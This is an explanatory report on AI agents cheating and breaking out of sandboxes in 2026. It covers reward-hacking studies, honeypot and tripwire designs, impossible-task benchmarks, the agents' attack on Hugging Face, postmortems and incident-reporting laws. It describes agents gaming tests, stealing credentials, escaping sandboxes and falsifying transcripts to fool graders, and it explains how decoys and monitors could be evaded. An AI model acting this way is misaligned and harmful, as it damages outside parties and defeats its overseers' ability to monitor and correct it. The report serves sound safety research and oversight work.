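The results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* are more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods to reduce ten problems in small open models, including reward hacking. Each method trained a model for about half an hour on one processor. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

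The study also shows that a correction can be too narrow. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise, so they needed several tests of each problem. Writing those tests requires knowing about the problem in advance, and nobody had a test for agents building a message board in a package store. The study also did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the most important unanswered question for a developer that keeps training its models on new and partly flawed tasks.

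The researchers caught the agents themselves reward hacking in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.

The security start-up Gray Swan launched the newest comparison between developers, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

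GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Such large differences mean that capable agents need not cheat often. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. But the figures do not show which training methods caused the differences, and ordinary tasks put less pressure on an agent than an unsolvable hacking test.

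### Why a lower rate still produces incidents

The number of incidents depends on both how many agents a developer runs and how often each one misbehaves. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, a million runs of tasks like Gray Swan's would include about 8,000 cases of cheating, though most would probably do little damage.

Serious attacks are much rarer, but the same arithmetic applies. Anthropic's July review found attacks in six of 141,006 hacking runs. If a correction made them a hundred times rarer, they would occur in about one in 2.35 million runs, and a developer could still expect about four in 10 million runs. If the developer instead halved the rate but ran five times as many agents, it would have two and a half times as many incidents as before.

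A rare shortcut may become common during training, because each time it earns a reward, the agent becomes more likely to use it again. Developers therefore need to detect such behaviour while it is still very rare, which takes a very large number of tests. To be 95% confident that agents misbehave in fewer than one run in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 runs without any misbehaviour, whereas Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise used 150 runs.

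## What can tripwires and canaries in training environments catch?

A tripwire is a planted object or rule that raises an alarm when an agent touches or breaks it. A canary is a planted marker, credential or task whose use reveals a leak or forbidden behaviour. Both could catch break-ins like those of 2026, in which agents collected credentials, opened files that weren't meant for them and looked for ways onto the internet. In recent tests, decoy files caught every leading model cheating at least some of the time. But a decoy only catches agents that come across it, and training may teach a model to avoid decoys while still misbehaving elsewhere.

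### Where the idea comes from

Security teams have used decoys against human intruders for decades. Clifford Stoll's 1989 book about tracking a spy through computer networks describes an early example. A honeypot is a machine or file that looks valuable but has no real use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. A canary token applies the same idea to a single piece of data, such as a fake password that alerts its owner when someone tries it.

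The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book, a tripwire tests an AI system without its knowledge and shuts it down if it crosses some boundary. Developers could add honeypots to tempt a badly behaved system into revealing itself. Many of today's tripwires only send an alert and don't shut the system down.

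### Five designs

| Design | What sets off the alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fake credential | Someone tries to use a planted password or key | Agents may find real credentials first |
| Decoy file or server | An agent opens the file or connects to the server | Agents may look at it out of curiosity |
| Outside-connection alarm | Any traffic from the sandbox to an address that is not on a permitted list | Much less useful where a task needs the open web |
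| Automatic probe | A test program succeeds at something the sandbox should prevent | Only checks the routes its designers thought of |
| Impossible task | An agent passes a task that cannot be passed honestly | Silent if the agent never submits its answer |

The case for fake credentials is that legitimate agents do so many different things that normal behaviour is hard to define. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog post by a security engineer, argues that it is much easier to define one thing an agent should never do, which is touch a credential unrelated to its task. But a well-behaved agent may read a credential file while gathering information about its surroundings. An attempt to log in with the credential is much harder to explain, so it makes a better alarm than reading the file.

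Automatic probes test the sandbox rather than the agent. A probe might try to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox every hour and raise an alarm if the page loads. This would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests, but it could easily have missed the gap in OpenAI's sandbox, because the agents there got out indirectly, through the package store.

### Tests with planted flaws

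Planted flaws also let researchers measure cheating without asking a person or another AI model to judge each transcript. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added such flaws to 21 text-based games and tested 12 models. Some games had a hidden file containing the answer, and others had a bug in the rules. In two-player games, an agent could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into them. The software recorded every use of a planted flaw.

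A model that ignored one kind of flaw often exploited another. GPT-5.4 mini never opened a hidden answer file, but in 40% of its attempts it exploited a bug. GLM-5.1 opened the answer file in 10% of attempts and read its opponent's instructions in 60%. A developer that planted only answer files would have concluded that GPT-5.4 mini didn't cheat, so planting several kinds of decoy is worthwhile.

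In a separate experiment, agents played series of ten games, and those that cheated once almost always cheated again. If agents in training behave similarly, a single alarm is a good reason to stop a run.

A second study, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), applied the method to ordinary programming and computer work. For each of 89 tasks, it put an "admin" folder containing the task's solution and grading tests in the agent's working area. The system logged any access to these files as it happened. The table shows the share of runs in which each model opened or changed them, depending on what the instructions prohibited.

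| Model | Nothing | Exploiting any flaw | Opening solutions or tests | Reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 7% | 16% |

The first column probably overstates cheating, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The last column is better evidence of misbehaviour, since those agents were told exactly what to leave alone.

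Clear prohibitions therefore make an alarm more meaningful, but they also reduce what the decoy can reveal. Unlike a planted folder, a flaw the developer doesn't know about can't be specifically forbidden. For this reason, Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second column the most realistic condition. Even with that warning, every model opened the files in at least 12% of runs.

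With that warning, half of the first contacts came in the first quarter of the run, so an automatic stop would often have prevented most of the remaining work. The method records only the planted flaws, so it counted an agent that cheated in some other way as honest.

### Tests with impossible tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function to return 2 while a test expected 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken the rules.

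GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when they involved large software projects, but only 2.9% of the short, self-contained ones. It passed 54% of a harder version of the large-project tasks, in which two tests contradicted each other. Letting it end the task and ask for human help reduced this to 9%. The same option cut the rate for another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

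The researchers also had to check that the tasks were impossible. They had used an AI model to change the tests, and for the large projects, 8.8% of the changes in one version and 3.4% in the other still let the original solution or an empty one pass. Without this check, the tripwire would have flagged some honest agents.

Transcripts from impossible tasks are also useful for testing monitors, because the researchers already know that every passing agent cheated. Two Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the large ones.

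Newer models cheat on ImpossibleBench so often that it no longer distinguishes them well. Roth and colleagues tested four of their five models on it in 2026, and all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. The same models cheated at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, another test of cheating. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four on ImpossibleBench, although it had opened the planted folder most often. These results don't establish that models became worse between 2025 and 2026, because the instructions greatly affect how often models cheat. In one part of the original study, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%.

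ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks could have served as an accidental trap of this kind, since a correct answer to one of them would have been suspicious. But the Hugging Face attack probably would not have triggered it, because the agents were reluctant to submit the answers they had worked out.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a developer puts a decoy in each of 100,000 runs. Harmless agents touch it by accident in 0.1% of runs. Seven runs are harmful, and each has a 50% chance of touching the decoy. The chance of at least one true alarm is:

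1 − 0.5⁷ ≈ 99%

This is far better than the 30% chance from reviewing a random 5% of transcripts. But there would also be about 100 false alarms and an average of 3.5 true ones, so only about 3% of the alarms would be real. If each alarm took half an hour to check, one person would need more than a working week to check them all.

The share of true alarms depends mostly on how often innocent agents touch the decoy:

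| Runs with innocent contact | False alarms | True alarms, on average | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3.5 | 26% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 3.5 | 78% |
| None | 0 | 3.5 | 100% |

A decoy should therefore have no innocent use. An account that no task needs, on a server that no run should reach, comes close. The "admin" folder falls short because agents opened its files in about 36% of runs when the instructions didn't prohibit it, which would produce about 36,000 alarms in 100,000 runs. Such a folder can help compare models but would be useless as an alarm in training.

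Another option is to raise an urgent alarm only when an agent touches two separate decoys. If the contacts are independent, harmless agents would do this in one run in a million, or an average of 0.1 times in 100,000 runs. Harmful agents would do it in a quarter of their runs, or 1.75 times on average. About 95% of the urgent alarms would then be true, and the chance of at least one true alarm would fall only to about 87%. But the contacts may not be independent, because an agent that opens every file it finds would touch both decoys.

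The 99% figure also assumes that the seven harmful runs are independent. If all seven follow the same plan, perhaps because the agents share a message board, they might all touch the decoy or all miss it, and the chance of detection would then be 50%.

### What developers have adopted

In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that it was adding "deception-based tripwires" and "automated probers" to its research systems. The probers are meant to test regularly whether security controls work. OpenAI doesn't say in the report what the tripwires are, where it has put them or whether an alarm stops the run.

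Some secrecy is sensible because decoys work less well once agents know about them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran a trial with 121 organisations, and 90% preferred not to advertise that they used decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The trial also found that badly configured decoys can miss intruders and create a false sense of security. An outside investigator with confidential access could check OpenAI's tripwires without revealing them.

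Anthropic's main tripwire is its live blocking monitor, a classifier that looks for aggressive probing of a test environment, attempts to escape from it, and unexpected internet access. Unlike a decoy, it doesn't depend on an agent finding a planted object. But it has to classify actions as suspicious or not, so it can make mistakes that an alarm on a fake password would not.

For hacking tests of unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now asks outside testers to take several precautions, which it also follows itself:

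- They confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed.
- They have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- They confirm that each task can be solved in principle.

Having the model attempt an escape can reveal more than a simple probe, because the model may find a route the designers overlooked. Checking before a run that tasks are solvable removes a common reason for agents to look for an escape route. But a task can also become impossible during the run, as in Anthropic's January case, and no earlier check would catch that.

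The electronics company Xiaomi checks its training environments in a similar way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on one of its models, describes a "hack agent" that searches programming environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses. Staff fixed what the agent found and reran it until it could no longer cheat successfully in any environment. That is a good standard for starting a training run, but the model being trained may become better at finding weaknesses than the hack agent.

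### Could training teach agents to avoid decoys?

The most serious objection to using tripwires in training is that the model may learn to avoid the alarm instead of the misbehaviour. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and half of those touch a decoy. The developer gives no reward to any run that sets off the alarm. After enough training, true alarms might fall from 500 to zero. From the alarms alone, the developer couldn't tell whether the model had stopped misbehaving or whether all 1,000 runs were still harmful and the agents had only learned to avoid the decoy.

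Discarding flagged runs instead of penalising them wouldn't fully solve this. Harmful runs that didn't touch the decoy could still earn a reward, so training would favour them over the runs that did.

Anthropic built a version of its live classifier for training and modified it "to avoid incentivizing the model to evade" the monitoring. The announcement doesn't describe the modification or give evidence that it works, so it's hard to judge how much it reduces that incentive. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

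A developer could also keep some decoys out of training and use them only in tests. If agents stopped touching the training decoys but still touched the others, the developer would know that the correction had been too narrow. The safest response to an alarm is probably to repair the environment before training continues, so that cheating no longer earns a reward whether or not it touches a decoy.

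Deliberately impossible tasks should either not affect training or reward the agent for stopping, because accidentally impossible ones already teach models to cheat. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training tasks that an agent can hardly complete without breaking a rule, so the desired behaviour is to refuse. The forum post *reporting tasks as reward hackable better than inoculation* proposes training models to report tasks that can be cheated. The training would include a few honeypots and some tasks believed to be secure, to check that the reports are honest.

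Models may also recognise a decoy without any training against it. *AutoHoney*, a study of scheming, planted honeypots in four real software projects and gave models goals that conflicted with their task. Models that recognised the test usually behaved better, though some still took the bait. A model that passes may therefore be safe or may have noticed the test, but one that takes the bait has clearly failed.

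Publishing details of decoys could help agents recognise them. One commenter on *we need a lot more rogue agent honeypots* objects that the post itself might end up in a future model's training data. But Infosecurity Magazine reports some evidence that human attackers become less confident when they know an organisation uses honeypots. If agents suspected that any stray password might be a trap, they might use fewer real ones. That would make decoys worse at measuring misbehaviour but could still prevent some break-ins.

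### When a planted credential might have caught OpenAI's agents

A decoy might have raised an alarm at several points in OpenAI's chronology. This is conjecture, because nobody knows whether the agents would have found or used it.

| Date (UTC) | What agents did | Possible decoy | Time before first command on Hugging Face's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Explored the package store and, in one case, used a leaked Hugging Face token | Fake Hugging Face token in the store | About 59 days |
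| June 26, 20:15 | Took administrator control of the store | Fake password that only an administrator could see | About 15 days |
| July 9 | Took full control of the virtual machine around a sandbox | Fake key on that machine | About 2 days |
| July 10, 09:41 | Shared 14 leaked Hugging Face tokens | Fake token on the message board | About 30 hours |
| July 19, 14:43 | Read 956 stored secrets | Fake secret among them | None (8 days after) |

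The May date is uncertain. The agents took their Hugging Face tokens from public sources, where OpenAI couldn't have planted a fake one without also catching outsiders. They might have ignored a fake token in the package store, or found it weeks later. The July 10 decoy is even less plausible, because OpenAI's security leaders didn't know there was a message board to put it on.

A canary would probably have been most useful on June 26. The agents shared credentials with one another over the following week, so there is a good chance that one would have tried a fake administrator password. Ordinary runs didn't need access to that password, so a false alarm would have been unlikely.

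A fake secret on July 19 would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it could have alerted responders, almost three hours before they began stopping the runs, that the agents had reached OpenAI's own credentials.

A tripwire on June 26 might have changed nothing, since the run continued after the next day's alert about scanning. Staff would have found the use of a stolen administrator password on the company's own package store harder to excuse than scanning, but someone would still have had to stop the run.

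## Do postmortems and reporting rules prevent recurrence?

Postmortems and reporting rules help prevent a repeat only if someone makes changes as a result and then checks them. Hospitals have formally reviewed serious incidents for decades, but they often settle for weak remedies such as retraining, and there is little evidence that the reviews make patients safer. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack contains stronger remedies than most hospital reviews do, but none of its 34 items has a named owner or a deadline. The main reporting rules for AI developers set deadlines that run from discovery, so a developer that takes six months to notice a break-in can still report it on time.

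### What a good postmortem contains

A postmortem is a written review of an incident. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google staff who keep the company's services running, describes it as covering what happened and when, the damage, how staff responded, the causes, and actions to prevent a repeat. Google's teams agree in advance which events require one. These include data loss and any failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand.

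That rule would have required OpenAI to do a postmortem on July 5, when staff restoring a crashed server discovered the takeover of the package store. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone started one before hacking tests resumed two days later.

Google's postmortems are blameless, meaning that the writers assume everyone acted reasonably on the information they had. People who expect punishment tend to hide mistakes, and then nobody can fix the cause. But the writers still have to explain people's decisions. For example, they could write "The responder let the run continue because scanning is normal in a hacking test," which shows what needs to change without naming anyone.

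A postmortem's follow-up actions matter most for preventing recurrence. Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) compares a bad and a good postmortem of the same incident. The bad one lists vague actions that nobody owns, while the good one gives each action an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a result that someone can check. Many organisations also set deadlines. For example, "By August 1, the network team blocks all outside addresses except package sites and shows that a test connection fails" includes an owner, a deadline and a checkable result, while "Improve monitoring of the package store" has none of these.

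### What hospital reviews achieved

The best evidence on whether postmortems work comes from medicine. After a serious error, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, in which a team reconstructs the event and recommends changes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) grades these recommendations by how likely they are to prevent a repeat. Strong ones change equipment or surroundings to make the error difficult or impossible, while weak ones rely on people remembering to act differently.

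*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) applied these grades to the 1,137 recommendations from all 227 reviews of the most serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. The last column below adds rough equivalents for AI agents.

| Strength | Share in Victoria | Hospital example | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
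| Strong | 8% | A connector that fits only the right tube | A sandbox with no route to the internet |
| Medium | 44% | A checklist | A monitor that alerts staff |
| Weak | 48% | Retraining or a new policy | A new escalation policy |

In 72% of the reviews, there wasn't a single strong recommendation.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 incident reviews from eight years at one large US teaching hospital. Only 106 of the reviews proposed solutions, 731 in total. Of these, 20% were training, 19.6% were changes to a process and 15.2% reinforced an existing policy. Several kinds of incident recurred during the study period, even though the hospital had already reviewed them.

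A large hospital would have some repeats anyway, and the study had no comparison hospital, so this doesn't prove that the reviews were useless. But in *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety*, Martín-Delgado and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies and found only two that showed, to some extent, that root cause analysis had improved safety.

Reviews can prevent recurrence when they lead to changes in design. The VA used its reviews of suicides on psychiatric wards to help write a checklist for finding and removing physical hazards. Watts, Shiner and colleagues (2017) reported that the suicide rate on these wards then fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions, and that the fall lasted. The study compared rates before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes in care may have contributed.

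It is hard to tell from a quiet period whether a fix worked. If an incident happens once every two years on average, there is about a 61% chance (*e*^−0.5) of a year without one even if the fix did nothing. Unlike a hospital, which can't repeat an operation, an AI developer can run thousands of agents in a copy of the old situation to see whether the error comes back.

### How the companies' reports measure up

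| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Agents' actions often to the minute, but little about staff decisions | Exact dates for the search, but only months for most break-ins |
| Causes | Detailed on software, tasks and training, but not on why staff let runs continue | Revised after six weeks, with no single root cause found |
| Actions | 34 items, with no named owners or deadlines | Many changes already made, but no date for the more robust offline monitor |
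| Later checks | Regular automated tests and oversight by a board committee | New tests before release and an outside inquiry |

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It explains these causes well but covers its own response much more briefly, and it is still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents in training and testing. That review could be the most useful part of the postmortem, because staff saw warnings on at least three occasions before the attack.

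Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents and published less technical evidence than Hugging Face did. The prompt could matter a great deal, since Anthropic's replays showed that a plain prohibition can stop an attack. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic and doesn't reflect on it deeply enough.

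OpenAI's plan compares fairly well with the hospital reviews. About six of its 34 items, or 18%, redesign the network or the sandbox, which is roughly twice the share of strong recommendations in Victoria. Another 13 concern training and testing models. Retraining changes a model's behavior more directly than a course changes a nurse's, but the correction can be just as narrow.

The missing owners and deadlines are a more serious weakness. If each of the 34 items independently had a 95% chance of being finished on time, the chance that all of them would be on time is about 17% (0.95³⁴). Without dates, outsiders can't tell which items are late. OpenAI may well track owners and dates internally, and its October and November announcements show that it has carried out some of the plan.

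It is also unclear how much the changes respond to the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent. That is reasonable if the work had already begun, but a postmortem should connect each cause to a remedy so that readers can see whether any cause lacks one.

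METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of the safeguards, and had found several new weaknesses. A postmortem should promise this kind of outside test. The weaknesses also mean that OpenAI's improved monitoring still had gaps three months after the attack.

### Why Anthropic's revision mattered

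Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures, but six weeks later it partly blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. Sealing the network fixes a misconfiguration, but reckless models may still cause harm where internet access is intentional, as Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise.

Anthropic still believes, almost certainly correctly, that proper isolation would have prevented all four break-ins. But it has also added tests for the behaviour itself, including a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution. Its earlier tests had never covered that situation and had not revealed misalignment this severe.

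The evidence for the second explanation was also better. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Because a first report can be wrong, developers should label the cause as provisional and set a date for revisiting it, rather than delay disclosure.

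### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The agreement excluded several subjects that a postmortem needs to cover:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
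- how it investigated the attack;
- whether its planned repairs would be effective;
- how the behaviour arose in training.

Greenblatt and the other investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

These terms fell well short of what METR had recommended on July 28, one day before the agreement. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data and judge whether the planned fixes addressed the causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

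OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, except the scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be quoted verbatim in the public version. It removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

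Critics argued that an inquiry on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, approved the questions, controlled the data and could refuse to invite the investigators again. Those dates left out the agents' takeover of a research cluster on July 19, arguably the most worrying part of the episode. Some critics wanted a body more like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents under its own legal powers and tracks what happens to its recommendations.

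In their defence, Greenblatt and the other investigators pointed out that they had taken no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for their analysis. OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and had a much fuller set by the third visit. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth.

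They acknowledged a conflict of interest of their own, which was that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stood by their findings.

The findings about the agents seem trustworthy, because the investigators checked how complete their data was and described its faults in detail. But the critics are right that the inquiry was too narrow to serve as an independent postmortem. It could not establish why staff let the agents continue or whether the fixes would last, which are the most important questions for preventing a repeat.

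### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's terms look considerably better on paper.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| Period | June 26 to July 13 | Includes transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Results | Published August 26 | None found as of November 23 |

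On November 23, METR's list of publications included no report on Anthropic's break-ins. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the list also omitted the August report on OpenAI. If the work began on September 9, when Anthropic announced the agreement, the first eight weeks ended on November 4. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, so a long inquiry is not necessarily a bad sign.

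In October, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that outsiders can examine evidence too sensitive to publish, then share reasoned conclusions.

Better access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the speed of research, not the break-ins. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

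The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had less access, relying only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. So a report may have no redactions simply because it contains little that the company wants to keep secret.

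Some secrecy is justified. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine. Cotra, who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, also points out that companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A commitment to an action with an owner, a deadline and a measurable result would be such a claim.

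### Who was told, and when

Both companies told the affected parties fairly soon after discovering an incident. Most of the delay came earlier.

| Who was told | Action | Developer's discovery | First notified | Delay after discovery | Delay after action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, maker of OpenAI's package store | June 26 | July 5 | July 6 | 1 day | 10 days |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | Same day | 9 days |
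| Victims of Anthropic's three later break-ins | April or later | July 24 | July 27 | 3 days | At most 117 days |
| Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 9 days | 81 days |

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after recognising it. Anthropic made its first three break-ins public after six days. By September 9, Anthropic had also notified everyone affected by the January case it found in August.

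The Philadelphia police objected to the entire time it took for them to learn of the false tip. A call on the day of discovery would already have been more than two months late, but the further nine-day delay is also hard to justify, because one phone call would have been enough to tell detectives to ignore the tip.

When a developer is slow to recognise that its own agents caused an incident, it can also waste investigators' time. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had to treat the attack as a possible crime by an unknown group, while OpenAI had the evidence of who had done it in its records.

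### What the reporting rules require

Two US state laws and an EU code set deadlines for developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to a government. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

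| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident | Covered |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | Probably covered, as its framework builds on California's |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Uncertain if the model is never placed on the market |

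SB 53 covers internal models because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, not by whether the public can use it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so its smaller part in the attack might have been enough for the rules to apply.

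The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. California requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that causes death or injury;
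- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack could plausibly fit only the last of these, because agents falsified parts of their transcripts to fool an automatic grader. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exception might not apply. Even if it doesn't, the state would have to show that the deception pointed to a catastrophic risk.

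California law probably doesn't require Anthropic to report Claude's four break-ins, because they caused no known deaths or injuries and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. So an agent can break into a real company, delete records and go unnoticed for months without triggering the duty to report. Reports required by the law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the victim, though data-breach laws may require a company to tell some victims.

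### Why the clock should not start only at discovery

Suppose the law requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of noticing it. One developer notices an incident on the day it happens and reports it 16 days later. Another takes 200 days to notice the same kind of incident and reports it 10 days after that. The first developer has broken the law and the second has complied, although the second took 194 days longer to report after the incident happened. The 15 days never begin for a developer that never looks at its transcripts.

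Starting a reporting deadline at discovery makes sense because developers can't report incidents they don't know about. A deadline that started when the incident began would also penalize developers for searching their old records. Under that rule, Anthropic would already have been months late when it discovered the January break-in in August, so it would have been safer for the company not to search.

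US health-privacy rules offer a compromise by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could argue that the reporting deadline for the takeover of OpenAI's package store ran from the June 27 alert, because checking the list of administrators would probably have revealed the takeover. Anthropic's case would be harder to judge because no alarm had gone off. Regulators would have to decide whether reading only a sample of the transcripts counted as reasonable diligence.

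A simpler improvement would be to require more dates in every report. California already asks for the date of the incident and whether it involved internal use. If developers also had to report when they got the first signal and when they recognised the incident, the state could see how long each developer took to notice an incident and to act on a warning. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined incidents, so the public may not learn which developers are slow.

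### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. According to Boone, the state wants a court to order changes at the company.

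Under such an order, a judge could set deadlines, require OpenAI to prove it met them, and appoint someone to check, none of which OpenAI's own plan includes. The state may also be able to demand internal messages and question staff under oath, which could show why the run continued on June 27.

The suit could also make other developers more cautious about what they publish. Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from OpenAI's own report, and a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write a shorter report. Outside lawyers were already involved in OpenAI's investigation and hired CrowdStrike and other experts for it. If more developers respond this way, voluntary postmortems will become less informative, and the public will depend more on reporting laws, which may not cover most of these incidents.
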